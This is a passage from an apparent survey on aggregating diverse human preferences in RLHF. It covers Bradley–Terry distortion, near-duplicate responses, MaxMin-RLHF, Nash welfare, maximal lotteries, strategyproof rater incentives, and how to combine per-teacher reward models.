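Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of pooled training has no upper limit, whatever the value of η, if the choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the leaderboard shows users new and highly ranked models more often.

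These theorems apply to one prompt at a time and assume that each response has its own score and that every teacher has the same η. In practice, one network scores the responses to all prompts, and some raters are more careful than others. The raters may also differ systematically from the eventual users. The ratio itself also depends on where the utility scale starts. If 1 were added to every utility in the opening example, the factor lost by choosing B in the first case would fall from 1.15 to 1.05.

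Measured losses can be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees as their utilities and simulated one error-free comparison per person in the training data. The theoretical bound is infinite for error-free comparisons. They used Nash learning to train a single policy for everyone, then compared it with the best fixed policy for each of six overlapping groups. For the worst-served group, the best policy's mean utility was on average 1.28 times the trained policy's. Choosing coffees at random gave a lower ratio, 1.12, because training raised the overall average but left several groups worse off. The experiment had only four options and did not test a standard reward model, so it is weak evidence of the typical loss in a chatbot.

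Distortion also doesn't show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much each person gains or loses compared with choosing between the options at random. Two policies with the same mean utility can distribute these gains and losses very differently.

### Ranking a response below one that everybody likes less

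If a reward model can set each response's score independently, pooling preserves unanimous preferences, because a response that all teachers prefer to another has a higher Borda score and so gets a higher reward. Real reward models use the same parameters to score every response, so they can't set each score separately and can reverse even unanimous preferences.

Suppose a reward model scores each response with a weighted sum of just two features, formality and clarity. All teachers like clarity, while 80% like formality and 20% dislike it. When two responses differ in formality, that difference always decides which one a teacher prefers. If the labels are error-free and every pair is compared equally often, the best-fitting weights are about 0.84 for formality and −0.40 for clarity.

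| Response | Formality | Clarity | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| F | 1 | 0.1 | 0.80 |
| G | 3 | 1 | 2.11 |

Every teacher prefers F to E, since F is clearer and equally formal, but the reward model ranks E higher because of the comparison between D and G. Teachers split 80–20 on that pair, just as they do on D and E, although D and G differ by three units of formality and D and E by only one. The reward model is a weighted sum of formality and clarity, so the difference in formality alone would give D and G a larger reward gap than D and E. A negative weight on clarity partly offsets this, because G is the clearest response as well as the most formal. The comparison between E and F favours a positive weight, but its effect is too weak because the two responses are so close together.

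According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur with a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Hollender and Kraiczy extended the result to more flexible reward models. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, they also found that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected.

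The theorem for weighted sums applies directly only if developers freeze a language model's internal features and train a final layer on top, but they often train the features too. The theorem also assumes that every teacher has compared every pair of responses to a prompt, whereas real data are sparse. It proves that the failure is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens.

### Near-duplicate responses

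As the previous section showed, four versions of A are enough to put A ahead of B. Removing exact copies is easy, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang formalised the problem, as Halpern and colleagues describe, by requiring that adding a response very close to an existing one give the two nearly the same reward and leave all other rewards nearly unchanged. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement. They fix this by weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. The weight w(y) is the fraction of randomly drawn points in that space that are closer to y than to any other response in the dataset, and a comparison between y and y′ has weight w(y) · w(y′) in the loss.

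If the answers A, B and C each cover a third of the space, four near-identical versions of A share one third. B then wins, as it did before the duplicates appeared. The procedure makes the result stable, but doesn't show that B was the right choice.

The guarantee requires a penalty on large rewards, a bounded response space, and preferences that change gradually as responses change. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of an answer, so measuring the distance between responses by wording alone would break the last condition. Developers therefore have to choose how to measure distance, and different choices can give different rewards.

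Worst-case guarantees based on rankings also usually weaken as more responses are added. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* avoids this by assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features. Its bounds depend on d, so adding a duplicate response doesn't weaken them. This assumption is common in theoretical work on RLHF, but people's values may not fit the features that a language model has learned.

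### Seeing more disagreements

Giving the reward model more features helps it distinguish responses, but it also exposes contradictions that no set of scores can resolve. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, by Dong, Yu and Poupart, splits the excess loss, meaning the loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of teachers' choices, into two parts:

excess loss = E[KL(p ‖ p̃)] + E[KL(p̃ ‖ σ(Δr))].

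Here p is the true share of teachers who prefer one response to another, p̃ is the average of those shares over pairs with identical features, and Δr is the difference in reward. The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information missing from the features. The second, the agreement cost, measures how badly a single set of scores fits the information that remains.

In their example, two-thirds of teachers prefer y₁ to y₂, two-thirds prefer y₂ to y₃, and two-thirds prefer y₃ to y₁. A score gap of log 2 would fit each comparison on its own, but the three gaps would add up to 3 log 2 around the cycle, and score differences around a cycle must add up to zero. If the features distinguish all three responses, the reward model does best by scoring them equally, and the whole loss is agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish y₁ from y₃, the averaged preferences become 50–50 for every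 pair. Equal scores fit these preferences perfectly, so the whole loss is embedding loss. The total loss is the same in both cases.

Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the excess loss that includes the frequency of such cycles, and extended it to DPO. They tested the trade-off on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they added feature dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

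The rise in the total doesn't follow from the split itself and probably reflects imperfect fitting or limits on the rewards. If the richer features keep all the information in the simpler ones, as the theory assumes, a reward model can ignore the additions and produce the same scores as before, so the best achievable total can't get worse with unlimited data and perfect fitting. Developers should expect richer features to reveal more conflict between teachers, but that alone isn't a reason to use simpler ones.

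Training the features and the rewards together doesn't reliably find a good balance either. Dong and colleagues modelled training in rounds, with high-reward responses becoming more common in each new set of comparisons. Neither the error from discarded information nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when all remaining responses have equal rewards. Projects that collect comparisons only once don't train in rounds like this.

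### Asking for more than one comparison

Asking slightly richer questions can recover much of the missing information. Pairs of labels from the same teacher, which Shirali and colleagues used to correct DPO, also help with the group in which 18.7% of teachers care intensely about A and every pair of responses splits 50–50. If each teacher compares A with two different rivals, and makes the two choices independently given their utilities, about 31% choose A both times. The figure for any other response is 25%, and this difference distinguishes A from the rest.

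Halpern and colleagues report two recent results, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues, that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the full mix of preference types under mild conditions. A developer who knew the mix could pursue goals other than maximizing mean utility. Suppose one response gives every teacher a utility of 2, while another gives half of them 3 and the other half 1. The means are equal, but a developer who wants to avoid leaving people badly off would choose the first. One comparison per person gives no basis for that choice, because indifferent teachers can produce the same votes as teachers split between strong opposing preferences.

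The extra answers help only if training uses the fact that they came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that, even with several comparisons per person, their lower bound of D still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote. Pooled training is such a rule. In a slight variation of their example, the response that matters most to the minority narrowly loses to every rival, so pooled training gives it little probability no matter how many comparisons each teacher makes.

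Another option is to ask teachers for the best of three responses. Under the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, where a teacher's chance of choosing each response is proportional to e^(ηu), A wins 38% of three-way contests in the same group and each rival wins 31%. This breaks the pairwise tie, even though each teacher answers only one question. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues that best-of-three choices reveal essentially the whole distribution of preferences, again under certain structural conditions.

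Response times could help without extra questions, since the time someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they prefer one option. Echenique and colleagues have developed methods that use this signal. But a rater may also take longer because the responses are long or the topic is unfamiliar, so developers would need to separate those delays from indecision.

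## Which rules have been proposed for choosing one policy?

Richer feedback can show how much each teacher values each response, but the developer still has to decide how to combine those values. In the first set of utilities from the previous section, the 60% majority values responses A, B and C at 1, 0.2 and 0, and the 40% minority values them at 0, 1 and 0.9. For each rule, the table shows the response chosen if the policy must always give the same one, the best policy if it may randomise, and the average utility each group gets from that policy.

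| Rule | Single response | With randomisation | Majority's utility | Minority's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | A | A always | 1 | 0 |
| Majority rule, maximal lottery | A | A always | 1 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | – | A 60%, B 40% | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Nash welfare | B | A 50%, B 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Generalised Gini | A | A 44%, B 56% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Worst-off group | B | A 44%, B 56% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
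| Borda score | B | B always | 0.20 | 1 |

### Mean utility

The utilitarian rule chooses the policy π that maximises

(1/N) Σ E[uᵢ(y)],

where uᵢ is the utility of teacher i, N is the number of teachers, and y is a response drawn from π. A developer can fit a separate reward model for each teacher, average the scores and train the policy on the average. Few raters give enough labels for that, so Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, assume that everyone's reward depends on the same small set of features. Their method learns the features from all the labels together, and learns each person's weights on them from that person's own labels.

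The classic argument for the rule is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. As Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise it, if a group's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and equal weights mean little unless everyone's utilities are in the same unit. For example, multiplying the minority's utilities by ten would raise B's mean from 0.52 to 4.12 and change the rule's choice from A to B.

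Critics usually object that the rule can sacrifice a minority completely, as it does here. A utilitarian can reply that the majority would lose more in total from a switch from A to B (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48) than the minority would gain (0.4 × 1 = 0.40). A utilitarian can also reply that people who lose on one prompt may win on the next, but this argument fails if the same group loses on most prompts.

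### The worst-off group

An egalitarian rule judges a policy by the group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed maximising

min over groups g of E[r_g(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r_g is a reward model for group g. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, only which labels came from the same person. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. Training then assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's labels, refits each model to its own raters' labels, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. In the policy stage, each round finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the policy to raise it.

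Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. An 80% majority of simulated raters preferred positive text and a 20% minority preferred short text. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. However, the conflict was mild because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so one text could please both.

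The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the raters. The raters formed three pairs of groups, and each group followed its own instructions about what to prefer. With 30 training raters from each group, the clustering step sorted every rater correctly by the fourth round. For comparison, the researchers trained single reward models on data in which one group outnumbered the other by up to ten to one. The table gives the results for the first pair of groups as win rates against the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts, judged by GPT-4.

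| Training | Reward accuracy, majority | Reward accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

Once the majority was twice the minority's size, the single reward model predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. In the other two pairs, the minority's win rate at 10:1 was 46.0% and 45.0%, against 56.0% and 55.6% with MaxMin-RLHF. The fairest comparison is with the 1:1 row, because the clustering experiments also used evenly split raters. Compared with that row, MaxMin-RLHF raised the six groups' win rates by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points, but 50 prompts are too few to distinguish most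 of those gains from random variation. The experiment is stronger evidence that a single reward model underrepresents minority preferences than that MaxMin-RLHF outperforms training on balanced data.

The main objection to the rule is that it ignores group size. If the minority in the A, B, C example shrank from 40% to 1%, the best policy under the rule would still give B 56% of the time, and mean utility would be 0.56, compared with 0.99 for A. A defender can reply that the rule is meant to protect small groups and that a developer can set a minimum group size, but whoever defines the groups then decides who is protected.

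Finding the worst-off group also requires a common unit and a common zero. If the minority's utilities were ten times larger, the minority would look better off, and the policy would give A 91% of the time. Comparisons determine only the differences between one teacher's rewards, so the developer has to choose the zero by convention, for example by setting every group's average reward for the starting model to 0.

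*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies the same idea to DPO. It minimises the largest of the groups' DPO losses, which requires a record of which group each label came from but no reward models. A group's loss measures how well the policy predicts the group's labels, which can differ from how well the policy serves the group. For example, if one group answers at random, its loss can't fall below log 2 (about 0.69), and it reaches that value only if the policy hasn't changed from the starting model. The worst-group rule would then leave the policy unchanged on every pair that group labelled, whatever the other groups preferred.

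Minimising the worst loss can also make the average worse. The paper therefore includes a compromise,

(1 − χ) Σ μ_g L_g + χ · max L_g,

where L_g is the DPO loss of group g and μ_g is its weight. Setting χ to 0 gives the weighted average and setting it to 1 gives the worst-group rule.

### Between the mean and the worst case

Several other formulas cover the same middle ground. Park and colleagues combine individual rewards into

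R(y) = (1/α) log[(1/N) Σ exp(α rᵢ(y))].

As α approaches 0, this approaches the mean, and as α falls towards −∞, it approaches the lowest individual reward. In the example, A scores higher than B when α is above about −1.5, and B scores higher below that.

Park and colleagues combine rewards for each response before training the policy, whereas MaxMin-RLHF averages each group's reward over all the policy's responses and then takes the minimum. Taking the minimum for each response gives B every time and leaves the majority with 0.2, but averaging first allows the 44–56 mixture, which gives both groups 0.56.

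Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities. Maximising it is the same as maximising Σ log uᵢ, so a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone with low utility. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broad approval over outcomes that benefit one group at another's expense. It needs no common unit, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies the product for every policy by ten, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But it needs a meaningful zero, because adding 1 to all the minority's utilities in the example would change the best policy from an even split to always choosing A.

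Park and colleagues mention one remedy, Nash's bargaining solution, which measures each person's utility from their own minimum. The result then depends on each person's worst response on the list. Suppose the developer added a fourth response that the majority values at 0 and the minority at −1. Nobody would choose it, but it would shift the minority's scale by 1, and the result would again be A every time.

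Mean utility, Nash welfare and the worst-off rule are all weighted p-means, (Σ wᵢ uᵢᵖ)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the mean, p near 0 gives Nash welfare, and p falling towards −∞ gives the worst-off rule. Changing p ordinarily requires retraining. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe projection optimisation, which replaces the nonlinear problem with a series of weighted-sum problems. One version combines policies already trained for separate objectives, with almost no further training. They also compute small sets of policies that are nearly optimal across a range of rules, so that people can compare policies instead of choosing p in advance.

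Generalised Gini rules sort people from worst off to best off and give the worst off the most weight:

Σ w_k u_(k), with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ w_N.

Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on the first person gives the worst-off rule. With three teachers from the majority, two from the minority, and weights of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 25, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.33, so A wins if the policy must give a single response. The 44–56 mixture scores 0.56 because no teacher does badly under it. One can object that these weights are arbitrary. The same is true of α, p and χ, although a developer who has to set a number can at least explain the choice.

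A minimum utility for each person, or floor, may be easier to explain. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximise mean utility while keeping everyone at or above the floor. With a floor of 0.3 in the example, the best policy gives A 70% of the time, and mean utility falls only from 0.60 to 0.58. They prove that a floor is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. In the example, the minority's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.48, which makes the weighted mean utilities of A and B equal. Raising the floor as far as possible gives the worst-off rule.

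One study compared several rules using people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. It estimated each person's utilities from these choices and calculated that person's gain or loss under each rule. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Some of them were worse off than under random choice under each of three policies: one that maximised mean utility, one that came from pooled training and one that followed randomly chosen annotators. Setting a floor on each person's outcome prevented this but lowered the average, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the reduction came from protecting a small number of people. The calculation reduced each chatbot response to 15 features and involved no actual training, so the size of these effects in a deployed chatbot is unknown.

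### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Other rules avoid comparing utilities altogether. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats. Let M(y, y′) = P(y ≻ y′) − P(y′ ≻ y) be the majority's margin for y over y′. The lottery p satisfies

E[M(y, y′)] ≥ 0, with y drawn from p and y′ from q,

for every distribution q. If one response wins every head-to-head vote, the lottery always chooses it, which is why it chooses A in the example.

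The maximal lottery mixes responses when majorities form a cycle. Suppose teachers prefer A to B by 60–40, B to C by 70–30, and C to A by 55–45. Whichever response a policy always chose, a majority would prefer another. The lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, so A gets 4/7, B gets 1/7 and C gets 2/7. This mixture wins exactly half the time against each response.

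Nash learning from human feedback extends the idea to language models, which have far too many possible responses to list. The developer first trains a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts which one a random teacher would prefer. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles. The policy then plays against versions of itself and earns the probability that its response beats its opponent's. Training aims for

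π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

With a short list of responses and no penalty for drift, π* is the maximal lottery.

The best argument for this rule is its guarantee on distortion, the worst-case ratio of attainable to achieved mean utility. No response beats π*, so P(π* ≻ a) is at least ½, where a is the response with the highest mean utility. The previous section gave the bound P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ η[L·U(x) − ℓ·U(y)]. Substituting π* for x and a for y gives L·U(π*) ≥ ℓ·U(a), so U(a) ≤ (L/ℓ)·U(π*) = D·U(π*). The rule's distortion is therefore at most D, which equals the lower limit given in the previous section. At η = 4.6, the policy achieves at least 43% of the attainable mean utility. Halpern and colleagues report that the guarantee still holds with a penalty for drift, provided that the policy is compared only with policies that have drifted no further from the starting model.

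Critics can object that the lottery counts how many people prefer each policy but ignores how much they care. If labels contain no mistakes, it also chooses A for the second set of utilities in the previous section, where B has the higher mean. The guarantee depends on teachers' mistakes. At η = 4.6, teachers make enough mistakes for the lottery to choose B in that case. But mistakes don't protect a minority that the majority firmly outvotes, and for the first set of utilities the lottery gives the minority nothing.

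The lottery handles duplicates better than the Borda score. Adding an exact copy of a response changes only how the lottery splits probability between the copies. But Halpern and colleagues warn that a near-copy can still change the lottery, however close it is to the original.

### Losses that imitate voting rules

A developer can also keep the ordinary reward model and change only the loss. An and colleagues designed losses to imitate two rules that choose a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat by majority. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Suppose 100 teachers compare all three pairs in the example. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 80 of their 300 judgements and B, A, C contradicts 100, so the Kemeny rule also puts A first.

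Let Δ be the reward gap between two responses, and let y be 1 if the teacher preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The losses for a single label are

Soft Kemeny: σ(−yΔ/τ)

Soft Copeland: −y · tanh(b[σ(Δ/τ) − ½]) + (λ/2)Δ².

As τ shrinks, the Kemeny loss approaches 1 for every label the ranking contradicts and 0 for every other label, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps growing with the size of the gap. An and colleagues prove that, in this limit, minimising the Kemeny loss gives the Kemeny ranking, or the closest ranking the reward model can represent.

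The result for Copeland is weaker because it covers only one pair at a time. Averaged over teachers, the first term of the loss is −(2P − 1) · tanh(…), where P is the share who prefer the first response. A 90–10 pair therefore counts eight times as much as a 55–45 pair, whereas Copeland voting counts them equally. With a large b and a small λ, the loss ranks responses as the Kemeny loss does. With a large λ, the gaps stay so small that tanh is nearly linear, and the ranking follows the Borda score. The same loss can put either A or B first, depending on its settings.

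An and colleagues tested the losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, fitting a separate score to each option. The Kemeny loss came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did, and the Copeland loss found the Copeland winner when majorities were stable. They did not train a language model, which could be harder. The Kemeny loss is nearly flat when the reward model is confidently wrong, so it does little to correct such errors. Also, no finite gap between two options' scores minimises the loss, even for a 51–49 split, so the policy would choose the narrow winner almost every time. A higher τ with a penalty on large gaps eases both problems, but moves the ranking back towards the Borda score.

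### Raters who label strategically

All these rules assume that raters label honestly, but under many of them raters can gain by being dishonest. Under mean utility, they can gain by exaggerating how much they care. The Bradley–Terry model interprets more consistent choices as a stronger preference, so a rater can exaggerate by choosing B over A every time instead of nine times in ten. If the minority in the example made B look worth 1.3 instead of 1, B's mean would rise to 0.64 and overtake A's. Raters can gain under the worst-off rule by understating how much they like the responses. If the minority reported half its true utility for every response, the policy would give B 77% of the time instead of 56%.

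A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method for maximising mean utility has this property. In the worst case for the mean-utility method, one rater strongly disagrees with all the others and exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. This reduces mean utility almost to zero, even though a high value was attainable.

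Requiring strategyproofness can also lower mean utility. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best mean utility. They treat training as an election and apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, by which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. The fixed voter may disagree with everyone else, and both options may be nearly worthless.

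Their own method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, avoids this limit by making stronger assumptions. It models each rater's reward as a weighted sum of d known features and computes a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of the weights from that rater's labels alone. It then takes the median weight for each feature. Suppose five raters put weights of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 on formality. The mean and the median are both 1. If the last rater exaggerates and reports 13, the mean rises to 3 but the median stays at 1. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method considers every median consistent with the data and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

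The median works feature by feature, so the method assumes that a policy can change its average level of each feature independently. This may not hold for text, where a more detailed answer is usually longer. If the assumption holds, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where n is the number of labels per rater. The bound on lost mean utility contains the terms √(d/k) and k√(d/n), so doubling the number of raters, k, requires four times as many labels from each to keep the second term constant. A median also ignores intensity, whether real or feigned, which could hurt a minority with an unusually large stake.

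Random dictatorship needs no such estimate of intensity. For each question, it draws one person at random and gives that person's favourite answer. Raters can't gain by lying, because a rater's report matters only if that rater is drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when utilities are weighted sums of fixed features, a single model can reproduce the rule's expected results by answering with suitable probabilities. In the worst case, the rule loses almost all the available welfare, since a large majority with a weak preference will usually overrule a few people with a very strong one. That pattern did not arise in their four datasets, where the rule lost only a limited fraction of the best attainable welfare.

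They also prove that pooled training is strategyproof if the system only ever chooses between two options, faces the same mix of questions in training and use, and learns from raters who make no mistakes. Under these conditions, it has the same effect on everyone's welfare, in expectation, as asking a random rater each time. The earlier example, in which the majority gained by falsely ranking C above B, falls outside these conditions. There the policy chose among three responses and optimisation pushed it towards the one with the highest reward, so a lie about B and C could change how often it gave A.

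Payments are another way to encourage honesty. Park and colleagues ask raters to spread probability over several answers and charge them an amount designed to make truthful reporting their best strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. None of these papers measures how often real raters label strategically. People who will live with the system's behaviour have more reason to do so than paid contractors, who may have little.

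### What the labels are for

The choice of rule also depends on why a developer consults raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may exercise authority, in which case their decision counts because they represent the people affected, whether or not it is correct.

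If labels are meant to extend the designers' judgement, disagreement is mostly error. A majority label is usually enough, and designers can overrule or replace raters who diverge from them. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The worst-off rule would make no sense in this case, because it would favour whichever group understood the instructions least.

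If labels are evidence about facts, such as whether a medication dose is right, a majority label is again defensible, and expertise should count. If they are evidence about community standards, such as what people find offensive, the developer wants to know how opinions are split, and Coyne recommends keeping the percentages. A preference model like those used in Nash learning would preserve them, but a majority vote before training would discard them.

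The rules in this section matter most if labels carry authority, since the question is then how to treat people fairly. Coyne calls majority rule the usual starting point, particularly when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some, but thinks a minority group may deserve extra weight. Coyne reads group-robust optimisation as an example of the authority view because its designers justify it as treating groups equally. Strategyproofness also matters more when labels carry authority. A designer who only wants evidence can check some labels and discard suspicious ones, but overruling people who have authority defeats the point of asking them.

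Coyne argues that raters have authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their judgments. Raters chosen because they agree with the designers would therefore lack authority, however carefully the developer aggregates their labels. A company that claims public authority for such a process may also appear to hand over responsibility that it has kept.

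Coyne recommends a separate procedure for each quality of a response: the designers' judgement for tone, expert evidence for factual accuracy, community evidence for offensiveness, and representative authority for political controversy. These qualities can still conflict within a single response, so someone has to decide how much each one counts. Coyne says this again raises the question of whether the designers, experts or the public should decide.

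## What changes when teachers' preferences are learned separately?

Fitting a separate reward model rᵢ to each teacher's or group's labels, as *LEMUR* (2026) does with simulated teachers, lets a developer apply several rules from the previous section, including mean utility and the worst-off rule. It also keeps the disagreement between teachers visible until the developer decides how to handle it.

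One option is to give each teacher a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and train a single policy to maximise

Σ wᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Another option is to train several policies, each with different weights, and choose between them later. A single network can also cover the whole range of weights if it takes them as an input, as in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026). In each case the developer can change the balance between teachers without collecting new labels.

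### Compromises that weighted sums miss

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every teacher and better for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the example from the previous sections, B dominates C because both groups value B more, while A and B are both on the front. Discarding dominated policies hurts nobody and doesn't require comparing one teacher's utilities with another's, but it usually leaves many policies to choose from.

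Weighted sums can overlook part of the front. Suppose two teachers value three responses as follows.

| Response | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Y | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Neither X nor Y dominates the compromise M, but no weighted sum of the teachers' utilities ranks M first. If Teacher 1 has weight w, X scores w and Y scores 1 − w, so at least one of them scores 0.5 or more, while M always scores 0.4. On a graph of the two teachers' utilities, M lies below the straight line from X to Y. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates the same gap between the Pareto front and the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for some choice of weights. *ParetoHqD* (2025) raises this gap as an objection to using weighted sums for language models.

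The objection is weaker if the policy can randomise. Choosing X half the time and Y the other half gives each teacher 0.5 on average, which dominates M. In general, as *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) notes, the front and the convex hull coincide once randomised policies are allowed. Language models already randomise, so a developer could reach any efficient compromise by mixing policies that weighted sums find.

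Finding the right mixture still takes some care, because modest changes in the weights can have large effects. Without a penalty for drift, equal weights make X, Y and every mixture of the two equally good, and any other weights produce only X or only Y. The penalty makes the shift more gradual. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives each response a third of the time, equal weights lead to X and Y 42% of the time each and M 16% of the time. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 raise X to 79%.

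These calculations also use each policy's average results, as the usual definition of the front does. But someone who asks a chatbot one important question gets either X or Y, not the average of the two. A developer who wants every answer to be tolerable to both teachers has a reason to choose M, and could find it by scoring each response by the lower of its two utilities and picking the response with the highest score.

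### Why learned rewards can't simply be averaged

Weights on the teachers' rewards mean little unless all the rewards use the same unit. Comparisons don't provide a common unit, because the Bradley–Terry model fits more consistent choices with a larger reward gap. If teacher i has utility uᵢ and reliability ηᵢ, the learned gap between A and B is ηᵢ[uᵢ(A) − uᵢ(B)], so more consistent teachers get more influence over the average.

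Suppose we could measure two teachers' utilities on a common scale. Teacher 1 values A above B by 1, and Teacher 2 values B above A by 2. Teacher 1 reads carefully (η = 3) and picks A 95% of the time. Teacher 2 is in a hurry (η = 0.5) and picks B 73% of the time. The table shows how much each teacher favours A, where a negative number means the teacher favours B.

| Measure | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Average |
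|---|---|---|---|
| True utility | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Learned reward | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Standardised reward | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Probability of winning | 0.91 | −0.46 | 0.22 |

Mean utility is higher for B, but the average learned reward is higher for A. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response and β is 0.1, the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. A teacher who never made mistakes could have even more influence, since the gap between that teacher's learned rewards for A and B would keep growing until training stopped.

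The usual remedy is to subtract the mean from each teacher's rewards and divide by their standard deviation. This cancels ηᵢ, because multiplying all of a teacher's rewards by the same number no longer changes the result. *DARC* (2026), a method for choosing between responses when reward models disagree, standardises rewards separately for each prompt. With only two responses, this gives every preference the same weight, so Teacher 2's stronger preference counts no more than Teacher 1's. Per-prompt standardisation also inflates the tiny differences seen by a teacher who barely cares about the prompt.

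*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) suggests standardising people's scores of chatbot responses over all of each person's ratings instead. This preserves differences in how much a person cares about each prompt, but it assumes that everyone's preferences are equally strong overall. The choice of rule may matter less for some purposes. When the PRISM researchers ranked chatbots with several aggregation rules, the rankings were similar, and mostly the chatbots in the middle changed places.

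The method in the last row of the table comes from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024). It replaces each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that response to a randomly drawn alternative. This puts every user's scores between 0 and 1, and it helped in training policies for individual users in a simulated maze. Dividing each user's rewards by their mean failed badly in the same test, which is unsurprising because comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the reward scale, so the mean can be close to zero.

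However, probabilities of winning don't solve the problem if the developer wants to average over users. Careful teachers still get larger gaps, as the table shows. The probability of winning averaged over all teachers is also the Borda score, so maximising it would bring back the ranking that pooled training produces.

More data doesn't supply the missing unit either. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) prove that the ranking by mean utility can be recovered if people judge the same pair repeatedly. The number of repeats needed is small and grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in mean utility between two options. But the proof assumes that η is known and the same for everyone. If η varies between people, repeated questions measure ηᵢuᵢ more precisely but don't separate ηᵢ from uᵢ.

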